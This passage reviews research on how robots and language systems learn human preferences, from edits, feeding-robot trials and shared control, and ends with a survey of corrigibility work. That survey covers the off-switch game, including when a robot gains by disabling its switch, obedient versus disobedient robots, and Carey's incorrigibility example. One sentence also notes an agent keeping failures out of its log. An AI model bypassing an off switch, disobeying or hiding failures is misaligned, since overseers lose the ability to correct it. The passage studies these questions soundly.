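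In the tests of CIPHER, GPT-4 played a user who wanted different things from different documents, for example bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for summaries of scientific papers. CIPHER was not given the document's type. The score is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 tasks, so lower is better.

| System | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
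|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated after every task | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Correct preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but supplying the correct preference would have cut them by 86% and 94%. Inferring the preference was the hard part, as it was for household robots in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. The learner in the second row, which ignores context, made the summaries worse than no learning at all, because it applied a preference for emojis or bullet points to documents where the user didn't want them.

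Three people later edited summaries to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with about 77% of those written with the correct preference.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a system can learn from edits: imitating the edited text, treating it as better than the original, or trying to reduce the amount of editing. The right one depends on how thoroughly people edit. Imitation works well if people fix everything they dislike. If they fix only the worst problem, the edited text is still far from what they want, but it is better than the original. Misra and colleagues show that, under an assumption about how people edit, the second approach leads back to the Bradley–Terry formula.

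A language model played the user in tests of the first two approaches. A thorough user edited each text to fit every preference on a list, while a partial user edited for a random few each time. After training with one type of user, each system wrote 200 new texts for a thorough user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to text length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
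|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With the partial editor, the model learned almost nothing about summaries from imitation, as the theory predicts. When the editor was thorough, training the model to prefer the edited text made summaries worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Combining the two methods was by far the best for summaries but not for emails. Misra and colleagues suggest keeping several trained versions and using a new user's first few edits to choose among them. This was never the best option in their main tests, but it avoided the worst results. No human took part, so we still don't know how thoroughly real people edit.

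Edits share two weaknesses with pushes. First, a lack of correction counts as approval. CIPHER treats a barely changed text as evidence that its current description of the user's preferences is right. If a user sent a drafted message unchanged and regretted it an hour later, the draft would still count as approved, because edits, like most pushes, come before the result is known. Second, the amount of editing is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. Changing a paragraph into bullet points takes dozens of edits, while correcting a wrong dose in a message to a carer might take one.

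### Correcting what the system has inferred

An edit shows what a person changed, but the learner has to infer why. A more direct approach is to show people what the learner inferred. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) tests this with choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. Suppose someone would rather watch *The Color Purple* than the parody *Meet the Spartans*. The films differ in emotional depth, humour, age and much else, and a standard reward model attributes the choice partly to each difference it can represent.

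Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour. Each dimension corresponds to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. In one version of the experiment, the person approves or removes each inference, and in another, the person can move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

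The system then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the weights make the person's choices $y_t$ probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the average of what the person approved or re-graded, with a strength set by $\mu$. If the person says that humour had nothing to do with a choice, the weight for humour moves towards zero, even though the choice alone would have changed it. This counters unintended learning, much as telling QuickLAP to ignore an accidental tilt does.

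Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices based on their own preferences, not assigned ones, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted choices it hadn't learned from. With no other feedback, limiting the system to the ten named dimensions made it more accurate than limiting it to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows what people's revisions added. Participants also compared two written profiles of themselves, one based only on their choices and one that also used their revisions. Positive scores favour the profile that used revisions.

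| Type of revision | Dilemmas: change in accuracy | Dilemmas: preference for the revised profile | Films: change in accuracy | Films: preference for the revised profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Re-grade | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the drop of 0.7 points. Revisions helped most after only a few choices, when the choices provided little information. This would suit a robot whose user can't give many corrections. But the accuracy figures depend on the right value of $\mu$, which the researchers chose after the experiment by testing different values on separate groups of participants. The best settings differed between films and dilemmas, so a new use would need a pilot study.

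In the films experiment, people who approved or removed statements clearly preferred the revised profile, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the system. A system's output can sway whether people approve of a description, just as it can sway how they rate a chatbot's advice, so users who inspect what a system has learned may still miss what is wrong with it.

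The participants corrected the system's account of what they expected to enjoy, but no one watched a film during the experiment. To test hindsight, researchers would have to ask them again after they had watched one.

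## Studies with disabled people who use assistive robots

Someone who eats with a feeding robot finds out within one meal whether they like how it behaves. Studies with disabled users can therefore test participants' own preferences, whereas most of the laboratory experiments assigned participants a goal to teach the robot. But the studies with disabled users are small, and hardly anyone in them corrects a robot by pushing it.

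### Who can push a robot arm

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that users control through a web page on their own phone or tablet. Six people with motor impairments, four of whom never feed themselves, ate a meal with it on a university campus. Two touched the screen, two used a stylus, one used voice control and one used a joystick held in the mouth. The robot could not learn from someone pushing its arm. Near the face, it stopped if the sensor on the fork measured more than 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple.

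Voice control and a mouth joystick have gaps too, because they don't work while the user is chewing or talking. This accounted for the largest differences in how long participants took over each bite. A user who relies on these controls can't object while chewing, so a system that learned preferences by counting silence as approval would record approval with every mouthful, even when the user wanted to object.

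The best way for one person to control a robot can also change. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help eating. Some wanted a button instead of voice commands while they watched television. Others said their preferred way of controlling a robot would depend on how tired they were that day, or change as their illness progressed.

A robot can also use signals that the person doesn't have to give on purpose. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and offers the next bite when chewing subsides. Fifteen participants compared its timing with that of two simpler rules.

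| When the robot offered a bite | Found the timing appropriate when eating alone | When eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| When the person opened their mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| When the sensors indicated readiness | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Two people with motor impairments later tried the sensors with a different robot, and both found the timing appropriate. The sensors were never worse than the simpler rules, but in each setting one of those rules did equally well. The sensors also help only with when to offer the next bite, because chewing doesn't show how close the arm should stop or how fast it should move.

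### Three ways to ask ten people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, compared three ways of collecting preferences, none of which requires pushing the robot. Their ten participants averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard measure of independence in physical tasks. The participants watched films of a one-armed wheeled robot fetching things for a meal and bringing them to a user in a kitchen. The preferences were about how fast the robot moved, how often it announced what it was doing, and how much distance it kept.

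| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two configurations, again and again | Stopped at 30 min, with about 41 of 153 pairs done |
| Free language | Watched the task in stages and commented by voice or text | 6 min 16 s |

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they felt they had done. Free language scored better than pairwise comparison on every measure. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant, but they report averages and error bars without a statistical test.

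The comparison with the questionnaire was much closer. Free language took two minutes longer, but participants found it less demanding mentally and physically and felt they had done better. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher with free language, which the researchers attribute to one of the ten participants, who had just done the pairwise comparisons and was exhausted. Without that person, free language scored better on these two measures as well.

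Asking participants to compare every pair was bound to do badly, since at their pace all 153 pairs would have taken nearly two hours. Other methods pick the most informative pairs and need far fewer, although Shankar and colleagues argue that even these are too demanding for people with severe impairments. In the University of Southern California experiment, comments took only about 11% less time per answer than choices. The Pittsburgh result is therefore good evidence against asking about every pair, but weaker evidence against pairwise comparison in general.

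Free language also needs more interpretation. If someone says "that scared me, it's too fast!", it's unclear whether the robot should slow down everywhere or only when it approaches. Shankar and colleagues had a language model sort each person's comments and background into the categories that occupational therapists use, such as muscle weakness, habits and surroundings. For each stage of the task, the model then wrote a default setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. The system then turned these into one decision tree per setting, made of yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot is approaching the user. It ran this process ten times, and a second language model picked the version with the fewest structural faults.

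Two experts checked the finished trees and found all 42 inferred preferences present and unaltered. Three occupational therapists, who worked without knowing the other ratings, then scored the language model's reasoning and the safety and accuracy of the trees on a five-point scale. All three therapists' scores fell within one point of each other 93.3% of the time for the reasoning and 90.0% for the trees. These figures measure agreement rather than approval, so a tree that all three therapists scored 2 out of 5 would still count as agreement.

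The therapists judged the trees safe and faithful to what participants had said. Their main criticism was that the trees never changed, whereas they would expect people to want fewer announcements as they got used to the robot. Participants also approved of the trees made from their own comments and said they would be willing to use the robot. But no robot ran those trees, and the researchers didn't compare them with the preferences from the other two methods. The study therefore shows that speaking freely is not much of a burden for people like the participants, but it doesn't show whether the robot would then behave as they want.

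### Whether a film can replace the robot

In the films, a hidden operator controlled the robot's arm, while the robot drove and made its announcements by itself. Shankar and colleagues defend the use of film by arguing that, for fairly simple tasks, people respond to a recorded robot much as they do to one in the room. One of the two works they cite in support is a 2006 comparison of live and filmed trials by Woods and colleagues. It concerned the direction from which a robot should approach a person, which is similar to but different from the Pittsburgh questions about speed and distance.

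*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, combines 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same or a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality. The researchers found no significant difference in how human-like the robot seemed, how strongly people felt they were with another social being, or how engaged they were.

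Those outcomes don't include preferences about how a robot should move. People could find a filmed robot just as human-like as a real one and still want the real one to keep further away. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that film and presence are equivalent. Results varied so much between studies that Esterwood and colleagues suspect the task, the robot's design or the user makes a difference. They also left out studies in which people didn't interact with the robot, whereas the Pittsburgh participants only watched. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found that physical presence affected what researchers could observe, but not what people reported about themselves. That supports using films to collect opinions, as the Pittsburgh study did, but not using those opinions to predict how people would behave around the real robot.

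Other comparisons of real and virtual robots measure attitudes too. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme measured trust in and engagement with a museum robot in the real world, in virtual reality and in an on-screen game. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* is a meta-analysis of acceptance across 30 studies with 1,944 participants. In *Do robots need bodies?*, Hindi (2026) reports that the answer from Esterwood's group at the University of Michigan was "it depends" by May 2026.

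Of the Pittsburgh settings, distance is the most likely to change with a real robot, because a filmed robot can't hit anyone. Viewers can judge from a film whether the robot talks too much, but someone who can't lean away from a real arm might well want more distance than they asked for on screen. Asking the same people again in the kitchen would be an easy way to test this.

### A feeding robot on campus and at home

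In the campus study by Nanavati's team, five participants and one of the project's community researchers, a disabled man who helped design the system, used the robot to eat meals they had chosen in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A typical bite took between 1 minute and nearly 2½ minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Even so, the six rated the robot above human caregivers for control over what and when they ate, and for their sense of independence. Five of them reported a lower workload than the usual baseline for the Task Load Index.

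Participants rated the robot's usability from F to A+, a range that an average would not show. The man who gave it an F can sometimes feed himself by another method and already had much of what the robot offers, but he thought it would help others.

The community researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He has quadriplegia and worked the web page with his mouth joystick. He could set the three positions the arm passed through (above the plate, at rest, and in front of his face), how close and how fast it came to his mouth, and whether it waited for his command between steps. After each change, he could test the new motion and adjust it again. He could also take direct control of the arm at any time.

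| What he changed | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Resting position | Settings menu, over several attempts | To keep the arm clear of his computer |
| Position in front of his face | Settings menu, over several attempts | To let the camera find his face reliably |
| Resting position again | Settings menu | So that turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth |
| The way the robot picked up some bites | Direct control for part or all of the motion | Because the robot found no acceptable path or missed the food |
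| The room | Requests to a caregiver | To move his laptop or joystick, and once to put a cap on his head because his forehead reflected the light |

He came up with the single-joint arrangement himself. In some light the robot couldn't find his face reliably, and he didn't want it moving near his eyes by itself. Steering it to his mouth manually took many separate movements, so he chose a resting position from which one button press would bring it there. Nanavati and colleagues had not foreseen this use of the menu.

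He made most of these changes because of the room more than his tastes. He spent alternate days in bed and in his wheelchair, and the height of the bed, the angle of the chair and the position of the plate all varied, so he began every meal by checking the positions he had saved. If a robot had learned from Monday's adjustments that he liked the arm to rest far to one side, it could have been wrong on Tuesday, when the laptop was somewhere else. The robot would have had to learn that the adjustment depended on where the laptop was.

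No setting could satisfy his preference for the fork to approach from below his line of sight. It kept arriving at eye level whatever he changed. This is an example of misspecification in an ordinary home, since a learner limited to the same motions could have received the complaint at every meal without being able to act on it.

He didn't want to control everything, either. The robot plans around a simple model of the objects near it, and when the researchers discussed letting him edit that model, he answered, "Totally automate that." Using the robot also changed his goals. He had hoped to eat while he worked, but found that he had to watch the arm and couldn't dictate text with his mouth full. By the end of the week, he had decided that food was worth his full attention.

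The robot needed a lot of help. It brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth without help in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% without help in five. An occupational therapist judged that he had gone from depending on others at meals to needing someone on standby. He said he would not expect his caregivers to set the robot up if it took too long, and that some foods he likes, such as ramen, would be difficult for it. He also said that if the researchers had not been waiting, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another.

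Other trials have put mobile arms in people's homes for longer. Nanavati and colleagues cite a wheeled robot that its user operated remotely over several weeks and that also fed them. In one publication on that work, a person with quadriplegia controlled the robot through a wearable device. Remote operation leaves the robot less to infer, but the person has to direct every movement.

### Personalising a meal in words

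Jenamani and colleagues built FEAST, a system that lets people adjust a feeding robot by asking for changes. In interviews, participants watched films of the robot and described what they would want from it. The researchers counted 46 types of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until it neared the head, while another, who had a tube in the windpipe, had to eat slowly.

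A user of FEAST types or speaks a request. A language model, GPT-4o, translates it into changes to the robot's behaviour trees, which are step-by-step plans with adjustable settings such as speed (low, medium or high). The software then checks that every new value is within a range the designers consider safe. The model can also add steps, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a withdrawal of the arm. Finally, the user gets a short summary of the changes.

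Some requests, such as "The robot is too slow right now," could be either a complaint about the moment or a request for a new setting. Translation worked better when the researchers first had the model rephrase these requests as specific changes to the software. QuickLAP turns a sentence into a change in hidden weights, while FEAST turns it into settings that the user can ask about and change back. The drawback is that the user has to think of the request.

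Users can also create their own signals. They describe a gesture in words and record a few examples of it, along with a few similar movements that should not count. The language model then writes a small program to detect the gesture. One of the project's two community researchers, who has a spinal cord injury and very little neck movement, used this feature to signal readiness for a bite during conversation. Talking would have set off the standard signal, an open mouth, so this user replaced it with a mouth held open for longer.

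In January 2025 the two community researchers tested FEAST at home over five days. Each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one in company. They adjusted the system as they ate, and reported a low workload and more control and independence than with a human caregiver. One found it easier to explain preferences to the robot than to the caregiver. In company, the other researcher, who has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite, wanted the arm to withdraw after each bite because it blocked the view of the person opposite.

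They had worked with the team since November 2022, and their feedback had already led the team to redesign the robot's fork, an improvement that no change to a reward function could have achieved. The forks on earlier feeding robots pointed forwards, which could block the user's view and forced the arm into large movements. The team mounted the new fork at a right angle to the arm, closer to the way a person's wrist bends during eating.

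Jenamani and colleagues estimate that FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for the robot of Nanavati and colleagues. The same team collected the requests, designed FEAST around them and did the scoring, so the comparison probably overstates FEAST's advantage. An occupational therapist new to FEAST also tried it and preferred it to a version without personalisation. Kashyap and colleagues describe FEAST's personalisation as broader and more interactive than that of VoicePilot, which mainly followed spoken commands one after another.

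In both home trials, people learned what to ask for by living with the robot, and they made their requests through a menu or in a sentence. Neither robot had to infer a preference from a push. This suggests that people can convey such preferences in language, but it doesn't show that they could have written the same requests before they had eaten with the robot.

### Control and the sense of agency

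A robot that infers preferences well can do more by itself, and some people may not want it to. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied this with 24 people who steered a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are changing things in the world. The robot blended its own command with the person's:

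$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

Here $a_{\text{user}}$ is the direction in which the person moves the joystick, $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the straight line to the object, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. The joystick still set the speed. As $\alpha$ rose, participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

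The arm also took shorter paths when the robot had more control, so participants tended to feel more in control when the path was less efficient (a correlation of 0.52). Because $\alpha$ affected both measures, this doesn't mean that inefficient paths make people feel in control. The 120 data points also came from only 24 people.

Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle between the movement a person asks for and the one they get is what matters. Suppose the person steers straight ahead and the robot's route lies 90 degrees to the left. With equal shares, the arm moves at 45 degrees to the person's command, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 it is about 72 degrees off. If the robot's route matches the person's command, the angle is zero whatever the share. A robot that had learned which route a person prefers, as well as where they are going, might therefore take over more of the work without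 making them feel overruled. The experiment didn't test this. Its robot always had the correct goal and took the direct route, and people still felt less in control.

When participants could set $\alpha$ themselves with a dial, it stayed at or near the starting value of one half in 54% of attempts. In two-thirds of attempts, they never moved the dial during the task. They may have liked equal shares, or using a dial and a joystick together may just have taken too much effort. A system that treated the dial setting as a preference would mostly have recorded the default.

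Collier and colleagues warn that these results can't be applied directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently, but they cite studies of intended users with similar results. In a three-week study, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm both manually and in an automatic mode. The automatic mode took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. In an earlier feeding study, users with impaired mobility also tended to prefer modes that gave them more control, even though these required more work.

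How much control people want over a robot varies by person and occasion. One person interviewed for FEAST said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control. Another wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals so they wouldn't have to specify everything. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that assistive robots should be fully autonomous, and examine the issue separately for different household tasks.

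Giving users more control doesn't always worsen results either. PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* describes a test in which full automation was the fastest and easiest mode but left users feeling less in control. With shared control, users felt more in control and 80% of tasks succeeded, compared with 67% under full automation. An evaluation based only on speed or effort would favor full automation, even though users might prefer to do more themselves.

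### How teaching a robot feels to the teacher

The order in which a robot asks its questions also affects people. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 14 university students ranked real robot motions, three at a time. In one task, a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon. In the other, a small table-top robot expressed happiness, sadness or anger by moving its head. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which motions to show next.

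The standard way is to ask the question whose answer will reveal most, so the robot shows motions that it currently rates as equal. As a side effect, the motions it shows get more mediocre as it learns what the person wants. Suppose a motion has two features, and the person wants as much as possible of the first and doesn't care about the second, so the true weights are (1, 0). Once the robot has learned this, the motions it rates as equal include (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both have a reward of 0, although the robot could already show the motion (1, 0), which has a reward of 1.

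The second method, CMA-ES, generates new motions around the ones that the person has ranked highest. The motions improve, but they become so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, generates many motions in the same way, groups similar ones together, and shows the person one from the centre of each group. The motions shown should be good and easy to tell apart.

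| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | Easy to use (0 to 8) | Average rank (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative question | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

Participants ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly above both alternatives. They also rated it significantly more adaptive than either, and significantly easier to use than CMA-ES. These ratings don't show which method learned their preferences best, because the researchers had no true weights to check against. In each of four simulated tasks with known weights, asking the most informative questions gave slightly more accurate estimates than CMA-ES-IG. CMA-ES-IG was clearly more accurate only when there were 16 or 32 features to learn, and the real tasks used four and six. So the method that asks the most informative questions may have learned students' preferences about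 as well as CMA-ES-IG, even though they liked it least.

This helps to interpret the Pittsburgh study. Some of the fatigue may have come from seeing no improvement from pair to pair, as well as from the number of pairs. Comparisons that visibly improved might be more bearable, though nobody has tried them with those participants. A student with a mouse can replay a nine-second motion with little effort. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers don't represent the people who would benefit most, and they propose trials with eye trackers, voice commands and devices operated by sipping and puffing air.

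### What nobody has compared

The two home trials of feeding robots involved three people in total, all of whom had helped to design the robot and co-authored the results. They knew what it could do and had good reasons to persevere when it failed. Even the larger studies are small. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests with nine able-bodied people, then eight who had difficulty feeding themselves. Studies of this size can reveal a need that designers missed, such as an approach from below the eyes, but they can't show how common it is. A five-day trial also can't show which preferences would last after the novelty wore off. Glaw's 2026 review of the research, *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore recommends longer studies in real settings.

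None of these studies included a group who stated their preferences in writing without seeing the robot, so we can't tell how much the films, the meals or the presence of the arm contributed. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) comes closest, with a web study in which 60 people read about five meals, such as chips eaten alone or raw vegetables shared with a friend, and rated a system's guesses about what they would want. After feedback on a single meal, they significantly preferred the system's guesses to those of a version that didn't learn, and its predictions became more accurate with later meals. Written feedback was evidently enough for the system to learn something about preferences for food and company.

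But the participants in that study didn't eat anything, so they couldn't discover that they had been wrong. A direct test would be to ask the same disabled users to choose their settings after reading a description, again after watching a film, and again after a week of meals, and to count what they changed each time. Their preferences for sauces might hardly change. The man who ate ten meals at home could probably have named his preferred sauces in advance, but he only had a reason to want a resting position one button press away from his mouth after the camera failed to find his face.

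## Evidence on human oversight of robots and text systems

The man who ate ten meals at home with a feeding robot watched the arm as it moved, could take control of it at any time, and could check his saved positions in a menu. Oversight requires a person to notice a problem, stop or correct it in time, and know what the system has learned. People may be able to do only some of these. For example, someone may see that a spoon is coming too fast but be unable to reach the control, or have a good stop button but not know that the robot counts silence as approval.

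### Noticing a problem

People supervising a robot in person can be good at spotting its mistakes when they know what it should be doing. In Wang and colleagues' shape-placing experiment, people missed few failures overall but missed more when the robot failed often. Expectations may partly explain this, since Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it.

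People may trust a robot too much when they have less to check it against. In an evacuation experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, a robot guided people through a building that then filled with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Participants in the shape experiment, by contrast, knew which hole was correct and heard no alarm, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that watching a robot fail doesn't always make people cautious about it.

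A visible motion is easier to supervise than a long text when the error shows in the movement and the person knows what the right movement looks like. For example, a person can see that a robot has misplaced a spoon, but may lack the knowledge to check a page of medical advice. Text has the advantage that a reader can go back over a draft or show it to someone else, and the draft has no effect until somebody uses it.

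An agent's log can be worse than either, because the agent may already have acted by the time someone reads it, and the log contains only what the agent recorded. In the software example from Lang and colleagues, the agent could keep its failed installations out of the log.

The time available to intervene also differs between robots and chatbots. People in the shape experiment usually stepped in near the end of the motion, when QuickLAP's delay of several seconds would be too long. A robot near someone's face therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on interpreting a sentence. With chatbots, the harm often appears after the chance to correct it has passed. The users who regretted sending messages a chatbot had drafted would have had little reason to press a stop button during the conversation.

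### Switching off as evidence

Switching a robot off ends the current motion, but it can also teach the robot something. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot had planned, $\xi_R$. Pressing the button stands for a halted path, $\xi_{\text{halt}}$, in which the robot follows its plan up to that moment and then stays where it is. The Boltzmann-rational model gives

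$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{halt}})}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{halt}})} + e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}$$

Suppose the robot starts 90% sure that its planned path is fine. The halted path scores 0, and the planned path scores 2 if it is fine and −3 if it is dangerous. With $\beta = 1$, a person would press the button with probability 0.12 if the path is fine and 0.95 if it is dangerous. After one press, the probability of danger rises from 10% to 47%, and the expected score of the planned path falls from 1.5 to about −0.35. Staying still then scores higher, so the robot has a reason not to resume the same motion when someone turns it back on.

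Pressing the stop button doesn't show what was wrong with the robot's planned path. The press also has the meaning given in the formula only if it makes the robot stay where it is. If the button makes a feeding arm retract, the designer has to compare the planned path with retracting, rather than with staying still, because someone might press the button just to get the fork out of the way.

### The off-switch game

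A robot can learn from a person's use of its off switch only if the switch works. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that maximises value for a person has an incentive to leave the switch alone. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch. It can turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

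Suppose a plan is worth 4 to the person if it is good and −6 if it is bad. The table shows the expected value of acting and of waiting at different levels of confidence. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Waits, person never errs | Waits, person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
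| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

Suppose a robot is 70% confident that its plan is good, and a good plan is worth 4 while a bad one is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because that person blocks every bad plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting at once or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result depends on the person's use of the off switch giving the robot information about the plan. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never be worth more than the better of the other two options.

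When the person sometimes errs, the robot in this example does better by bypassing them once its confidence passes about 93%. For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how closely the decision follows the plan's value. $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person's decisions follow the plan's value more closely.

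Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because the robot would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only partly rational, a robot will leave the switch enabled only if it has some uncertainty. The paper therefore warns against building such systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

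The game also has no penalty for asking. If each interruption carried a penalty of 0.5 for the person, waiting at 95% confidence would be worth 3.3 even if the person never made a mistake, and acting at once would be better.

### Robots that are confident in the wrong model

The robot's confidence in the table might be misplaced. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that inferred a person's weights from their orders, then chose the best action under those weights, even if that meant disobeying. With the right features, it did better than a robot that always obeyed, because it could correct the person's mistakes. With features missing, it in effect treated orders it couldn't explain as errors, so it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot.

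A robot given irrelevant features along with the correct ones was more obedient than a robot given only the correct ones, but it still performed better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features instead of too few. But Bobu and colleagues pointed out that a richer model also makes misspecification harder to detect, so the robot may stay obedient for the wrong reasons.

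Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the ordered action. With their estimation method, the weights should nearly always do so. If they often don't, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

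Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the right thing. In Carey's example, an action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person and the alternative is worth 1. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot doesn't know which. One time in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot is still unsure about $\theta$, but the action now scores higher than the alternative for both values, so nothing the person says can change its choice.

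When $\theta$ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the mistake causes a loss of 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the possible gains from all the other cases combined. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the faulty robot evaluates the command with the same faulty reward. If designers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

The hard-coded version also fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward that exactly matches what it would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, though how to keep a capable system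 from working around it remains unsolved.

Carey's criticism also applies to the check on early orders. Suppose a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then carry out the bad action every time.

The arm in the first push study already had something like Carey's separation. Its springy controller gave way to a push regardless of what the robot had learned. A person could therefore easily interrupt the current motion, but the robot wouldn't necessarily learn correctly from the interruption.

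### When the person and the robot read each other

A robot can become impossible to correct even without a programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns building one of two Tetris shapes. After the first two blocks, a block at the side fits both shapes, while a block on top fits only the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot's probability for it is $b$. A standard robot assumes that people choose evenly among equally good moves, so a block at the side raises that probability to at most

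$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.3, the result is 0.46, which is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. A block on top would also lead to the wrong shape. Once the robot assigns the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds, no move by the person can stop it from completing the wrong shape.

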